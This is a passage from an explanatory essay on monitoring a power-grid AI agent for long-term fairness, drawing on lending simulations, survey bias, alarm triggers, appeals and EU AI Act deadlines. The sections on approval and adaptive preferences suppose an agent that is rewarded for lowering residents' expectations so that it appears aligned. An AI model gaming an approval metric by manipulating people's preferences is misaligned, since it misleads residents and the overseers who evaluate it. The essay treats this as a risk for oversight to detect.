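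This is a documented case of unequal service, but people rather than an agent made the decisions. The correlation also does not prove that the number of requests caused the delays. An agent that learned from the same requests could still reproduce the pattern. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which studies New York's 311 system for municipal complaints, likewise notes that the quality of such data depends on who takes part.

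Equal outage rates are also an optimistic assumption. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites an analysis in which socially vulnerable American counties had about twice as many outages lasting at least an hour as less vulnerable counties, and about three times as many lasting at least eight hours. *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025) reports that neighbourhoods with lower incomes and more Hispanic residents had extended outages after the 2021 winter storm in Texas.

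Uneven sensors can hide such differences. If the second district had 50% more outages than the first, its 40 sensors would record as many outages as the first district's 60, and the districts would look the same to the agent. It would start sending new sensors to the second district only if the outage rate there were more than 1.5 times the rate in the first.

### Fair lending rules with delayed effects

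Even with accurate data, a rule that looks fair today can harm the group it is meant to protect. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied a bank that lends to two groups, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A loan therefore raises someone's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

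If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit then turns away some people whom a loan would help, but it avoids loans likely to hurt the borrower. When the researchers required it to lend to the same share of Black and white applicants, it made enough risky loans to lower the Black group's average score.

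The same rule did no harm when a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank was then so cautious. Equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group, did no harm at either ratio. Liu and colleagues also showed that fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. An evaluator therefore has to know how decisions affect people later and where the data are wrong, as well as whether approval rates are equal.

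The study covers one round of lending and judges borrowers' welfare by their credit scores. Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues extended it to many rounds (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). The equality-of-opportunity rule widened the gap in credit scores between groups, but the disadvantaged group also received considerably more loans. Whether the rule helped that group depends on how much a loan is worth compared with a good credit score, a value judgment that the borrowers could help to make.

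They also found that equal treatment in every period does not guarantee equal treatment overall. For the grid, suppose the agent repairs 80% of faults within a day in a calm year and 40% in a stormy one, with the same rates in both districts:

| | Faults in the calm year | Faults in the stormy year | Repaired within a day over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 100 | 10 | 84 of 110 (76%) |
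| Second district | 10 | 100 | 48 of 110 (44%) |

The evaluator should report both the yearly and the overall figures. The yearly figures show that the agent did not favour either district in a given year, and the overall figures show which residents have spent more time in the dark.

### When people stop applying

These lending models assumed that people keep applying however often the bank rejects them. Recent work has dropped this assumption. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulated lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting differences in wealth based on real income data. People in a group apply more often when the group is wealthier or has recently received loans. The researchers trained lenders with different goals and ran each for 3,000 episodes. The table shows results for lenders whose training took people's reactions into account:

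| Goal in addition to profit | Profit (millions) | Gap in average wealth | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Equal approval of creditworthy men and women | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Highest possible wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

The lender that aimed for equal approval rates soon achieved them, after which its fairness goal had no further effect. Men started wealthier, applied more and eventually received four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women receiving a loan in each episode peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Monitoring only approval rates among applicants would have shown near-perfect fairness while women gradually stopped applying.

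Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal outcomes, but their results show only that penalising the wealth gap closed it, as one would expect. The lender that maximised the poorer group's wealth also had an outcome goal, yet women's wealth grew ten times as fast as men's and a large gap opened in women's favour. The simulation also assumes that a default never reduces a borrower's wealth, so it cannot reproduce the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues found.

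The finding about applications is more useful to a grid evaluator. If households have to apply for backup power, she should count how many in each district apply as well as how many succeed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that an institution sees results only for the people it selects. On the grid, the agent never learns how much a battery would have helped a home that did not get one.

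### When approval rises for the wrong reasons

The evaluator could also ask residents whether they approve of the agent, but the agent's decisions can change who answers. In a simulated lending market, *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* found that people who felt unfairly treated dropped out. Their departure, rather than better treatment, lowered the measured unfairness. Suppose 60 of 100 households approve of the grid agent. If 25 of the 40 that disapprove buy generators and ignore the next survey, approval rises to 60 out of 75, or 80%.

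The agent's decisions can also change what people want. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted to limited options. Suppose the agent recommends Plan A for years, and the community advocate gets used to low coverage. Her coverage weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the utility she assigns to Plan A rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Plan A moves from last place to first in her ranking, and the agent appears perfectly aligned with her although its recommendation hasn't changed. If developers trained the agent to maximise approval, the training could reward it for lowering people's expectations.

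Judging the agent forever by the advocate's original values would also be a mistake, since she may have changed them for good reasons. The evaluator should report the agent's score by both sets of values, ask the advocate why she changed her mind, and show her other affordable plans without saying which one is in use. If residents of a similar city without the agent have not changed their views, the agent's decisions are more likely to have influenced the change. The survey should include people who have left the service or stopped applying.

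### Setting up the monitoring

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that changing data require continuous maintenance of fairness instead of a single check. For the grid agent, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Before launch, record every metric for each district, along with the stakeholders' current values and the date.
2. While the agent runs, track outcomes by group, both for each period and in total. Count who applies, complains and leaves.
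3. Collect some data that the agent does not control, for example from sensors at randomly chosen homes.
4. Decide in advance which changes will trigger an investigation.
5. When a trigger fires, find the cause, and ask stakeholders again if their values may have changed.
6. Give residents a way to appeal, and give a named person the authority to withdraw the agent.

*Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) points out that citywide averages can hide a heavy burden on one community. It also describes "vertical fairness", which gives more consideration to communities that an outage would hurt more. An evaluator who adopts this standard should track outages among households with medical equipment separately. She should also compare the agent's forecasting errors between districts, because forecasts tend to be more accurate where there is more data.

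Triggers need to account for random variation. Suppose two districts each have 200 faults a month, and the agent repairs 80% within a day in one and 72% in the other. Because of random variation, this gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level in only about half of all months. If the agent treated both districts identically, a trigger that fired after any significant month would still raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Requiring two significant months in a row reduces this to under 3%, and would still detect the eight-point gap within a year almost nine times out of ten. For severe harm, such as a death after a ventilator loses power, a single case should be enough to fire the trigger.

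Once a trigger fires, the evaluator has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. If the data are skewed, she can reweight them or add sensors. But the priority rule itself may be the cause. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) shows that disparities can arise from the structure of both strict priority and weighted rules, so better data alone may not remove them.

### Asking stakeholders again

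Questioning stakeholders every year would catch gradual changes in their values. The evaluator should also question them again after a sharp rise in electricity prices, a major update to the agent, a new kind of complaint or an unexplained gap between districts. Each round should repeat some earlier comparisons in the same words. People often change their answers when the options seem nearly equal, so she should look for changes that are larger than this ordinary variation or that many people share.

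In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) want the system itself to do much of this work. They distinguish "hard ethics", the limits set by law and safety rules, from "soft ethics", the choices that remain within those limits. For the grid, the regulator's 85% floor on fault survival is a matter of hard ethics, while the balance between cost and coverage is a matter of soft ethics. They propose that systems collect and revise people's soft preferences during operation, and negotiate when those preferences conflict. Designers would specify in advance how the system may learn and update preferences, rather than the preferences themselves.

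The proposal's main example is a drone that monitors the environment. It may have to fly differently near homes, where privacy matters more, or in seasons when it could disturb wildlife. Rules written before launch can easily miss such differences. The proposal is a research agenda with no experiments, and it leaves open how a system can update preferences without making manipulation possible. If an agent's decisions lowered residents' expectations and the agent continually adjusted to them, it would be treating the effects of its own decisions as new instructions.

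Separating fast decisions from slow ones would reduce this risk. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a fast controller that ranks individual items and a slower process that chooses the fairness target. The grid agent could similarly reroute power within seconds, while people would review any change to the weights for cost and coverage before it took effect. Autili and colleagues also recommend recording the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation. A reviewer could then tell whether the agent changed its behaviour because of a storm or because someone had changed the weights.

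### Appeal and withdrawal

Residents should be able to ask a person to review a decision, and that person must have the power to change it. Appeals can reveal harms that no metric records, such as outages in a building where the sensor never registers them. But appeals cannot replace monitoring, because people who rarely request repairs may rarely appeal either.

An individual household cannot easily opt out of the agent, because leaving a shared grid means buying its own power supply. The operator can withdraw the agent for everyone, but only if another way of running the service is ready. In 2020, a British government algorithm downgraded hundreds of thousands of students' grades and disproportionately affected those at tuition-free schools, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*. The government was able to abandon those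 results within days because it already had teachers' assessments. A utility that lets its engineers forget how to plan without the agent would have no such fallback.

### Duties under EU law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some monitoring of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their name, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system must monitor how it works and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

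These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This could help an evaluator who needs to compare outcomes by ethnicity or disability.

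Even after 2027, the Act may not cover the grid agent. For electricity, the high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing or operating the supply. Software that reroutes power during a storm could qualify, but software that only recommends where to put batteries might not. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions also excludes critical infrastructure, so residents would need the utility or national law to give them a right of appeal.
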